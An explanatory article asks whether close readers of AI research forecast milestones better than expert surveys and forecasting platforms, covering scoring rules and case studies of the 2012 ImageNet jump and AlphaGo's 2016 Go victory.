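# Do close readers of AI research forecast milestones better than expert surveys?

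## What counts as a close reader, and how can forecasts be compared?

AI forecasting means predicting, ideally with probabilities, when AI systems will be able to do particular things. Some forecasts come from surveys sent to hundreds or thousands of AI researchers. Others come from websites where anyone can enter a forecast and change it later. Still others come from people who read new AI papers as they appear and write down what they expect next, in a blog post or a bet. Several milestones, meaning defined achievements whose date anyone can check, surprised most of those who had forecast them: the jump in image recognition in 2012, a computer's victory over a Go champion in 2016, accurate prediction of protein structures in 2020 and gold-medal mathematics in 2025. Some readers of the papers claim to have expected them. It would be useful to know whether they did, and whether their forecasts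 are right more often than those from the surveys and the websites.

Governments and companies already plan around such forecasts. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have discussed how to estimate when AI systems might become capable enough to pose systemic risks, and whether to combine their estimates into one industry view, according to CADE's meeting report, *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The available forecasts differ widely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare several in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and staff checked. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In early 2026, the median forecast on the website Metaculus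 was about 2033 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had moved to about 2030. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, since Metaculus sets a lower bar than many. But Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. It matters whose forecasts have been accurate, because a ministry that expects AGI in 2030 will spend its money differently from one that expects it in 2047.

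### The forecasters

In an expert survey, the organisers send a questionnaire to many AI researchers and combine their answers, usually into a median. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey up to that time. The organisers contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded.

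A forecasting platform is a website or market that combines many people's forecasts and updates the result over time. Metaculus publishes a time-weighted median of its users' forecasts. It also publishes a more elaborate figure that gives extra weight to users with good records and moves the result away from 50% to offset a known human bias.

A close reader is a person who follows new papers in a field as they appear and has put a dated forecast about it on record. The record is as much a part of the definition as the reading. Plenty of people read everything and never write down a date, and some of them will later remember having expected whatever happened. Nobody can check that. (Even among written forecasts, the ones people quote tend to be the ones that came true.)

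Close readers and survey respondents overlap a lot, since everyone who answers an expert survey is a researcher and presumably reads papers. But survey answers usually don't reflect much thought about the particular question. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and each respondent got four of them at random, so a specialist in computer vision could easily face a question about writing hit songs. The questionnaires are also quick. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the 2016 one took 12 minutes. The invitation to an older survey, reprinted in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), said it would "only take a few minutes to fill in". The 2016 survey was deliberately short because a long one might have attracted mainly researchers with strong views,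 but its shortness limits what we can learn from the answers about careful expert judgment. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting, though they also think that familiarity with the technology puts researchers among the people best placed to guess.

Platform users can also be close readers, since anyone on a platform may read every new machine learning paper. The combined forecast then includes close readers' views, diluted by everyone else's. It may also include the views of superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions. Sometimes a survey also goes to people who are effectively close readers. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with 8 "AI forecasting domain experts" and 10 superforecasters, and those experts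 specialise in the subject of the survey. Two forecasts by the same person would also deserve different amounts of trust if one took ten minutes on a survey form and the other followed a day of debate on a platform.

Lab staff who know unpublished results belong in a separate category. A new capability probably exists first inside the company that built it, and Sarma and colleagues note that the labs hold the most informative data on AI's role in AI research. An employee who has seen internal scores may correctly forecast a gold medal, but an outsider could not have done the same by reading. In practice, it is hard to separate these insiders from close readers, because a close reader may work at a lab or have friends at one, and a forecast doesn't show whether the forecaster had heard a rumour.

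### What makes two forecasts comparable

A survey's forecast of a milestone can be fairly compared with a blogger's only if both concern the same event, were made at about the same time and state probabilities. There also has to be a clear rule for deciding the outcome. Real pairs of forecasts often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

Forecasts are comparable only if they predict the same event, and questions that seem to describe nearly the same event can get very different answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The format of the question also affects the answers. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would reach a set probability,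 and half gave the probability that it would arrive by a set year. For the question about every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they average the two. A blogger whose forecast is ten years more accurate than the survey's may therefore have outperformed only the answers to one version of the question.

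The date of a forecast matters because later forecasters have more information. A forecast made a month before an event should be better than one made five years before, so a better score for the later forecast is little evidence of skill. Platform forecasts, unlike survey answers, change over time. Metaculus staff score them by averaging over the life of the question, weighting each version by how long it stood. That is sensible for judging a platform alone, but a comparison with a survey is fairer if it uses the platform's forecast from the weeks when respondents were filling in the form.

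Forecasts are also hard to compare when they don't state probabilities. "I wouldn't be surprised to see this by 2025" could mean a 15% chance or a 60% chance. A year alone is almost as ambiguous, since it may be the year the forecaster thought most likely, the year by which they saw a 50% chance, or the year by which they were confident the milestone would be reached.

To resolve a forecasting question is to rule on what its outcome was. This is fairly easy for a gold-medal score at a competition, but takes a lot of work for AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), forecasters had to predict the year in which more than half of the institute's own panel would agree that AGI exists. The panel's vote decides the outcome even though the question defines AGI in detail, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile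 professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Most close readers and platforms forecast whether something will *happen* by a date. The 2023 survey asked when tasks would be *feasible*, which it defined as "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab would choose to. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) used the same definition. A task can be feasible for years without anyone doing it, so the probability that it happens by 2030 can be no higher than the probability that it is feasible by then. For milestones that have already happened, treating the respondents' feasibility figure as their forecast of the event therefore favors them, because they should have given the event itself the same probability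 or a lower one. But if 2030 passes and nobody has done the task, the respondents may still have been right that it was feasible.

Forecasts of AI capabilities and forecasts of their effects can also have different dates and both be correct. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labour until 2045.

### Scoring a forecast

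The Brier score is the usual way to turn a probability and an outcome into a number. For one event it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Over many events one takes the average, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose forecaster A gives a milestone a 10% chance of happening by the end of next year, and forecaster B gives it 40%. If it happens by then, A scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and B scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, so B does better because lower scores are better. If it doesn't, A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.16.

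The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the modern form, which is the one above. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, puts a minus sign in front so that higher is better. Published scores can be compared directly only if they use the same convention.

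Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by writing down something they didn't believe. To see why this one works, suppose the true chance is q and the forecaster writes p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% does best, on average, by writing 70%. No forecast can reduce the term q(1 − q), which is the same for everyone who answers the question.

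A comparison in bits is often easier to read when the probabilities are small. It is log₂(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what happened. In the invented case, B gains log₂(0.40/0.10) = 2 bits on A, one for each doubling from 10% to 40%. If the event had not happened, the comparison would have been between B's 60% and A's 90%, and B would have lost about 0.58 bits. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the probability a forecaster gave to a series of independent outcomes is the product of the separate probabilities. Logarithms turn products into sums, so bits can be added across such questions. If A and B repeat their 10% and 40% on similar questions, B is still ahead after one event that happens and three that don't, but behind after a fourth that doesn't.

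The Brier score and the log score, which is measured in bits, can differ a lot when an unlikely event happens. Suppose one person gave the event a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998, which are nearly equal, but their log scores differ by 3.3 bits. The worst possible Brier score is 1, whereas a forecaster who gave the event 0% loses infinitely many bits. MacKay compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game.

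Forecasts of when something will happen often give a distribution over years. Grace and colleagues got three points from each respondent (for example, the years for 10%, 50% and 90%), fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged everyone's curves. The natural way to judge such a forecast is by the percentile at which the result falls, that is, how much probability the forecaster had placed on that date or earlier. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute panel, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, put 25% on its arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Arrival in 2039 would fall at their 25th percentile, which is early but consistent with their forecast. A result at the 2nd percentile would be much stronger evidence against it. The distribution can also be converted into a yes-or-no forecast. The median expert thought arrival before 2100 was 80% likely, so the chance of arrival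 by 2039 is roughly 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, which can be scored with the Brier formula.

Vague forecasts rarely look bad when judged by percentiles. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over the next hundred years will seldom see a result at the 2nd percentile. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) therefore uses the principle that a distribution should be as narrow as possible while its stated ranges still contain the outcome as often as claimed. Metaculus staff address the problem with a score that amounts to averaging the Brier score over every possible cut-off date, so needless width worsens the score.

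### Why one event cannot rank forecasters

B's two bits don't show that B is the better forecaster, because the true chance may have been 10% and the event happened anyway. Similarly, if an event's true chance is 50%, a forecaster who says 60% will outscore one who correctly says 50% whenever the event happens, which is half the time.

More questions help identify the better forecaster, but only slowly. MacKay finds that over 100 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10 percentage points still has a 16% chance of outscoring one who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance is 2%, but few people have made 400 scorable forecasts about AI. Having many competitors also makes the best forecasters harder to identify. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with many contestants and found that the winner is less likely than one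 would think to be among the few best forecasters, even though the more accurate of any two contestants will probably score better. Thousands of people post opinions about AI progress, so having made the most precise prediction of the last surprise among so many is weak evidence of skill.

Even over long records, forecasters' scores are hard to compare unless they answered the same questions. If they did, the unavoidable term q(1 − q) cancels, and in the long run differences in score measure relative accuracy, as *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) shows. With different questions, the term doesn't cancel. A perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on events that are all coin flips and 0.09 on events that all have a 10% chance. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across different sets of events. By that reasoning, a blogger's average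 on questions the blogger picked can't be fairly compared with a platform's average on different questions.

Checking calibration is also not enough. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained on three occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on his scale. The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.19, because they were high on the wet occasions and low on the dry ones. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) also argues that constant forecasts can be calibrated and still give people little to act on.

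Forecasts of individual milestones are worth examining alongside long forecasting records. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, fuzzy ones. A person can build a good record on next quarter's benchmark scores (results on fixed sets of test problems) and still miss every large jump. Looking at individual milestones lets us see what people wrote before a jump and what evidence they had, but we need their longer records to see whether they also expected jumps that never came.

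## Did anyone predict the 2012 jump in image recognition?

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that people have labelled by what they show. From 2010 to 2017, researchers ran a yearly contest on part of it. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the program then had to label new ones, choosing among 1,000 categories. It could name five categories for each photograph, because some categories are very narrow (120 are breeds of dog) and each photograph has only one official label, even if it shows both a dog and a sofa. The top-5 error is the share of photographs whose official label is not among the five.

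*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own account, lists the entries from the contest's first five years. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a University of Toronto team trained only on the contest's data and got 16.4%, which was 9.8 percentage points better than the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team with 26.2%. The winning error rate had fallen by only 2.4 points the year before. Toronto also submitted entries trained on additional ImageNet photographs, which reached 15.3%. That is the lower figure people use when they describe the 2012 result, as they often do, as a fall from 26% to 15%.

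The Toronto program, now known as AlexNet after its main programmer, Alex Krizhevsky, was a deep neural network, which passes an image through many layers of simple units. Training adjusts the connections between the units until the outputs match the labels. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable parameters, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper. At the time, most vision researchers designed the visual features that their programs looked for by hand. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) counts no deep-learning entries in 2010 or 2011 and one in 2012. A year later, the vast majority of teams used deep networks. Later figures in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) show that the winning error kept falling until the contest ended.

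| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox and partner | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

### Forecasts from before the contest

No public forecast from before October 2012 seems to have given a figure for the contest's result, though it is hard to be certain because someone may have posted a good guess on a mailing list that nobody has checked since.

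There is no expert median forecast of the 2012 jump to compare with a close reader's, because the surveys of the time asked about much broader milestones. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel's *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011) asked 21 people at a 2009 conference when AI would pass the Turing test, get through third grade and do Nobel-quality science. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) asked about human-level machine intelligence, as did the survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Large surveys with narrow milestones came later, and Metaculus did not open until 2015.

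Extrapolating the past trend would have given a poor forecast. Another improvement of 2.4 points would have brought the winning error to 23.4%, 7 points above the actual result. That forecast would also have been too optimistic for every team except Toronto, since the runner-up did slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The organisers had swapped some categories for dog breeds, so small differences between the years don't mean much. Someone who followed only this contest had some reason to expect progress to stall.

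### What a close reader could have seen

Signs of the jump appeared in other contests and in preprints (papers posted publicly before peer review). Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, were training neural networks on graphics processors, video game chips that suit the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks. In August 2011 their system won a contest on recognising German traffic signs with 99.46% accuracy, against 98.84% for people. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, which they posted in February 2012, reported an error of about 11% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten categories. Krizhevsky had helped to create CIFAR-10, and his own neural network had an error of about 21% on it in 2010, so neural networks had nearly halved their error in less than two years.

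Most vision researchers saw little reason to care. Jitendra Malik, a leading computer vision researcher at Berkeley, recalls in Communications of the ACM that the field regarded CIFAR as a "toy" dataset. The doubt was reasonable at the time, since a method that sorts thumbnails into ten categories could easily fail to sort full-sized photographs into a thousand. Speech recognition had also produced encouraging results. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto group, says in an interview (Galanos and Hinton, 2024) that two of his students showed in 2009 that neural networks were slightly better than the existing technology at one part of the task. By 2012, Google had put them into Android phones.

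The best clue came about three months before the contest. In July 2012 Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues posted *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, a preprint about dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training so that the network doesn't come to depend on particular ones. Among its tests was the ImageNet data from the 2010 contest. The network's first guess was wrong 42.4% of the time, and the previous record was 45.7%. (Error on the first guess is naturally much higher than top-5 error.)

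So a person who read that preprint in July could have forecast, with fair confidence, that a neural network would do very well in October if Toronto entered one. The size of the win would have been harder to foresee. A lead of about 3 points on first guesses doesn't suggest a lead of nearly 10 on the top-5 measure, and the group was still improving its network. Krizhevsky and colleagues eventually got the first-guess error on the same 2010 data down to 37.5%, about 5 points lower than the best result an outsider could have read about before the contest.

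### What Hinton's group and Malik said

The group acted as if it expected good results. According to the University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize to be preserved*, Ilya Sutskever, a fellow student, persuaded Krizhevsky in 2011 to train a network on ImageNet. Krizhevsky then spent about a year adjusting and retraining it on a computer with two graphics cards. That year of work is some evidence that the group expected to do well, but it doesn't tell us how likely they thought success was, and other teams also worked hard and lost.

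Malik, by contrast, was a sceptic. He writes that before 2012 he and other mainstream vision researchers did not think neural networks could compete with their hand-designed methods. He remembers telling Hinton that convincing the field would take results on the real-world datasets it used. By his account, Hinton took this to heart, and Malik likes to think the conversation helped inspire AlexNet. He wrote this nearly five years after the contest, when it was clear who had been right, and he doesn't report what Hinton answered. In his telling, neither man gave a date or an error rate, but Malik did say in advance what evidence would persuade the field.

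Malik, who attended the October 2012 workshop where the Toronto team presented its result, reports that everyone was impressed but that people still argued about whether it was fragile and whether it would carry over to other tasks, such as locating objects in a picture. Some also worried about local minima, mediocre solutions where training might get stuck because no small adjustment improves them. Hinton complains in the interview that people had believed this for years without ever checking whether it happened.

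Hinton had backed neural networks for forty years and was right about them, but that doesn't mean he forecast the 2012 jump. As a graduate student in Edinburgh in the 1970s, he kept promising his supervisor that he would switch to the rival approach if he couldn't make neural networks work within six months. Six months later he would need another six. He jokes that it was lucky he never told the supervisor it would take fifty years. For most of that time, any date he gave for their success would have been too early.

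### What vision researchers put in writing

Andrej Karpathy, then a young vision researcher, left a better record than most, including a forecast that failed. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (April 2011), he considered how much further accuracy on that benchmark could rise. The best published result was about 80%. He had studied the leading method and reported how its accuracy changed with different settings. He had also labelled 400 of the images himself, getting 94% right. He thought it would be hard to go above 80%, though improvements up to about 85–90% might be possible. His reason was that the 50,000 training images were too few to contain examples of everything in the test set.

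Cireşan's group reached about 89% within ten months, near the top of his range. By 2015 the best systems were at 95%, and Karpathy added a note to the post saying that his prediction was "way off". It is difficult to imagine a closer reader of that benchmark. His mistake seems to have been treating a limit of the methods he knew as a limit of the data. (The forecast also had no date, so later results could refute it but never quite confirm it.)

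His next prediction was gloomier and vaguer. On 22 October 2012, less than two weeks after the workshop, Karpathy published *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, which discusses a photograph of President Obama secretly pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To get the joke, a computer would need to understand mirrors, how scales work, what the man on the scale can see and why people worry about their weight. Karpathy concluded that "we are very, very far and this depresses me". He doubted that more data and a few training tricks would be enough, and suspected that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world. The essay mentions ImageNet only as one of several narrow tasks and doesn't mention AlexNet.

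In March 2023, a little over ten years later, OpenAI showed its GPT-4 model explaining visual jokes. The model had no body and had learned from an enormous amount of data, so Karpathy's doubts about the method now look mistaken. But his "very, very far" can't be scored, because readers would disagree about whether ten years is far.

In 2014 he measured human performance on ImageNet itself for the organisers' paper, which he co-wrote. This took a lot of practice, since few people can tell 120 breeds of dog apart. The better of two trained annotators had a top-5 error of 5.1% on 1,500 test images, and the other had 12.0%. GoogLeNet, that year's winning network, had 6.7%, so the better annotator was still more accurate.

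The human lead lasted about five months. In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which describes this as the first published result to pass the human figure. *Introduction to Computer Vision* instead credits ResNet, which came later that year. The Microsoft margin was tiny, and with only 1,500 images, chance alone could easily have moved the human figure by a percentage point in either direction. ResNet's 3.57% is therefore the first winning result in the table that is clearly lower. A forecast of "human level" would also have been hard to judge unless it specified which human, since Clarifai's 11.7% in 2013 was already slightly better than the second annotator's score. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* itself warns that its result doesn't mean machines see better than people in general.

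By then simple extrapolation had begun to work. After the 4.94% result, one online commenter said the lowest error rate had been halving every year and expected about 3% at the 2015 contest. This overstated the progress in 2013, when the error rate fell by less than a third, but the forecast was only about half a percentage point too low. The same approach had failed in 2012, when all the earlier results came from a different kind of program.

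### A bet on learning without labels

Some close readers expected too much too soon. On 23 September 2014, Alexei Efros, a vision researcher at Berkeley, made a bet with Malik about R-CNN, a system that Malik had helped to develop after AlexNet changed his mind. R-CNN was trained first on ImageNet's labelled photographs and then on a smaller benchmark, PASCAL VOC, where the task is to find objects and draw boxes around them. Efros suspected that the first stage might not need the labels. Malik would buy him a gelato if some method matched R-CNN on PASCAL within a year without any extra human labels (Efros 2023, *The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!*).

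Efros lost the bet, though his own group came fairly close with *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), in which a network learned by predicting how patches of a photograph fit together. The network scored over 5 points higher on the standard detection measure than a similar network trained on PASCAL alone, but about 8 points lower than R-CNN.

His idea eventually worked. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) reported 76.6% on PASCAL detection after training without labels, against 74.7% after training with ImageNet's labels. By that comparison, Efros was right about labels but nearly four years too early. The 2019 systems were much stronger than the original R-CNN, though, so an earlier method may have met the literal terms of the bet.

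Malik won this bet nearly three years after the contest proved him wrong about neural networks, and he was reading much the same literature both times. There is no survey or platform forecast to compare with these predictions, so they can't show whether close readers did better than anyone else in 2012. The papers contained a usable warning by July of that year, but apparently nobody outside Toronto used it to make a forecast that anyone can now check.

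## Who expected a computer to beat a top Go player by 2016?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In October 2015 a program called AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the three-time European champion, 5–0. Its maker, the London company Google DeepMind, did not announce the match until 27 January 2016, when the journal Nature published a paper on the program. AlphaGo then played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won 4–1. People commonly considered Lee the world's strongest player, as Vazquez Nunez writes, though Ke Jie of China ranked higher by then. AlphaGo beat Ke 3–0 in May 2017.

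People had been predicting for years when a computer would beat a top Go player, but nobody seems to have made similar predictions about the 2012 image contest. One forecaster had also read a relevant preprint and said publicly what he expected to follow from it.

### Why Go was hard for computers

Chess programs look ahead through possible moves and replies, then score the positions they reach, largely by adding up the value of the pieces. Neither step works well in Go. A chess player has about 35 moves to choose from and a Go player about 250, according to Big Think, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Go stones are all alike, so counting them is a poor way to tell who is winning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in May 1997 using moderate chess knowledge and an enormous amount of search. Two months later,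 The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) called that approach powerless against Go.

Around 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom and others found a way to judge positions without a scoring formula, known as Monte Carlo tree search. To evaluate a move, the program finishes the game from there many times with quick, mostly random moves and counts how often it wins. It gives more of these playouts to promising moves, but it also keeps checking moves it has hardly tried. A common rule, called UCT, is to try next whichever move has the highest value of

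w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of playouts the move has had, w is how many of them it won, N is the number of playouts for all moves together and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with 36 wins in 60 playouts gets about 0.88, and a move with 5 wins in 10 gets about 1.18. The program tries the second one next, even though it has won less often, because ten playouts are too few to dismiss it.

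The makers of the Go program Fuego report in IEEE Spectrum (2014) that it beat Chou, a Go master with almost 20 years of study, in August 2009, although it was programmed with only the basic rules of the game. They played on a small 9×9 board, however. On the full board, programs still played like good amateurs.

According to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), AlphaGo combined tree search with two deep neural networks. The policy network proposed likely moves, so the search could ignore most of the 250 available. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, which partly replaced the playouts. DeepMind trained the policy network to imitate human players and then improved it through games against itself. David Silver, who led the project, says in IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) that a win made the program more likely to repeat the kinds of things it did in that game,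 and a loss made it less likely to.

### Forecasts up to 2014

In 1997 John Tromp, a computer scientist and good amateur player, bet the programmer Darren Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match by the end of 2010. Tromp won the bet with a 4–0 victory. About a year later he lost a second match 3–1 to a different program, so Cook had been only slightly too optimistic.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, aimed much higher. He wrote in *Cracking Go* (Hsu, 2007) that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years". The article came out in October 2007, and AlphaGo beat both Lee and Ke before the ten years were up. Hsu expected the machine to use the same brute-force analysis as Deep Blue, though, and AlphaGo didn't work that way. A critic at the time objected to exactly this part of the forecast. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force*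 replied that Monte Carlo search was obviously the most promising direction. The critic was closer on the method, and Hsu was right about the date. (Strictly speaking, Hsu forecast only that such a machine would be feasible.)

In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita, who had written a Go program, extended the trend in playing strength and concluded that computers would pass the best humans in four years. Miles Brundage, then a graduate student interested in AI policy, reports this on his blog, where he also assesses his own predictions, as in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). Yamashita was only a year off. But progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015. DeepMind's later jump in playing strength seems to have roughly offset the slowdown, which would make the forecast's accuracy partly luck.

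The most frequently repeated forecast is Coulom's. In March 2014 his program Crazy Stone beat a leading Japanese professional with a head start of four stones. Alan Levinovitz of Wired asked him when a machine would win without a head start. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said. "But I do not like to make predictions." The article appeared on 12 May 2014, according to American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014). A program beat a professional without a head start 17 months later.

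Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped run two of the early surveys on human-level AI, noted in his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, that Go programs had been improving by about one dan (a rank for strong players) a year. If that continued, he wrote, "they might beat the human world champion in about a decade". That conditional claim may well have been true, but the rate of improvement didn't continue.

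Coulom knew as much about computer Go as anyone, and Bostrom measured the trend and extended it, as forecasters generally recommend. Neither could have known about DeepMind's plans. Silver told IT Brew that the team worked on AlphaGo for about two years before the Lee match, so the project was probably just starting when Coulom gave his interview.

### Two preprints in December 2014

The first public evidence that neural networks could play Go well came in two preprints, posted within two weeks of each other. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh used records of expert games to train a network of the same general type as AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 image contest. The network had to predict the expert's move from the board position, a bit like giving a photograph one of 361 labels. A Go position means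 the same thing when rotated or reflected, and Clark and Storkey built this symmetry into the network so that it wouldn't have to learn every pattern separately in each orientation.

Their network predicted the expert's move 41.1% of the time on one collection of games and 44.4% on another, clearly better than earlier results. A random guess among 250 moves would be right 0.4% of the time.

Predicting experts' moves well doesn't guarantee good play, since a program that imitates experts for nine moves and blunders on the tenth will usually lose. Earlier programs that predicted moves had not become strong players. Clark and Storkey therefore had their network play without search, choosing each move from the current board without considering any replies. It consistently beat GNU Go, a well-known program that doesn't use Monte Carlo search, and won some games against Fuego, which does, while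 taking a fraction of the time.

The second preprint, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had stronger results and more interesting authors: Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver. As a student, Sutskever had persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet, and Huang and Silver worked at DeepMind. Their 12-layer network predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions. A 6-dan human predicts about as well, since Go experts often disagree about the best move.

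Without any search, this network beat GNU Go in 97% of games. It also played about as well as a state-of-the-art Monte Carlo program that simulated a million positions for each move.

Anyone who read this could see that a program using the network to guide the tree search should be stronger than either alone, since the two were about equally strong and worked in completely different ways. It was much less clear how good such a program could get. The network matched the best existing programs, but those still played at amateur level, far below Lee Sedol.

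### Brundage's forecast

On 6 January 2015, less than three weeks after the second preprint, Brundage added to his predictions about DeepMind for 2015 and 2016. He wrote on Twitter that, besides its work on video games, "they will prob make some big progress on Go". Two years later, he explained that he had based this on the paper by Maddison and colleagues. The paper had made him think that DeepMind might continue working on Go and that deep learning could help a lot.

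He was right about the company, the game and the period. As far as we know, he had no inside knowledge, and he wrote the forecast nine months before the Fan Hui match and a year before Nature made the result public. His forecast is good evidence that someone could learn something useful about the future of Go by reading preprints promptly.

Brundage predicted only big progress, not that AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol. He gave no probability and mentioned no human opponent. A program that easily beat Crazy Stone but lost to every professional would probably also have counted. Even if the forecast is counted as correct, its Brier score would be 0.20 if "prob" meant 55% and 0.02 if it meant 85%, so we can't tell how well he did. It was also one of several guesses he made about DeepMind that week. On 1 January he had suggested that by 2016 the company would have mastered many hard video games from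 around 2000, a forecast he later described as misguided and vague.

Other people also thought ten years was too long. At a 2015 AI conference, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games, recalled a gathering of specialists about a year before the announcement at which people generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. However, Brundage published these recollections in February 2016, after the Fan Hui result was public.

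| Forecast made | Forecaster | Date for beating the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Hsu | possible by October 2017 |
| 2011 | Yamashita | about 2015 |
| May 2014 | Coulom | about 2024 |
| 2014 | Bostrom | about 2024, if the trend continued |
| January 2015 | Brundage | none (big progress in 2015–2016) |
| 2015, reported in 2016 | Bowling | 2020 at the latest |

The forecasts from 2007 and 2011 were more accurate than the two from 2014, even though the later forecasters had more information. Hsu and Yamashita made theirs during or soon after the rapid early gains from tree search, while Coulom and Bostrom made theirs after progress had slowed. There are too few forecasts to conclude much from this pattern.

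### How far ahead of the trend was AlphaGo?

By late 2015, a close reader had more evidence than the two preprints. Researchers at Facebook had combined a neural network with tree search, and their program darkfmcts3 rose by two or three dan within a few months, to a solid 5 dan on the online server KGS. At Bostrom's rate, that gain would have taken two or three years. An experimental version of another program, Zen, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly also because of neural networks. These were small efforts, and Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook had only one researcher dedicated to Go.

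DeepMind had 15 to 20 people and far more computing power. In a post of 27 February 2016, Brundage used the Nature paper to estimate how much the hardware had contributed to AlphaGo's strength. The paper gave Elo ratings, in which a player rated 200 points higher should win about three games in four. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors and was rated well over 3,000, in the professional range. The smallest version tested, with 48 processors and one graphics processor, was rated around 2,200. Brundage thought this version was slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, going by their published ratings, and perhaps no stronger than the latest Zen.

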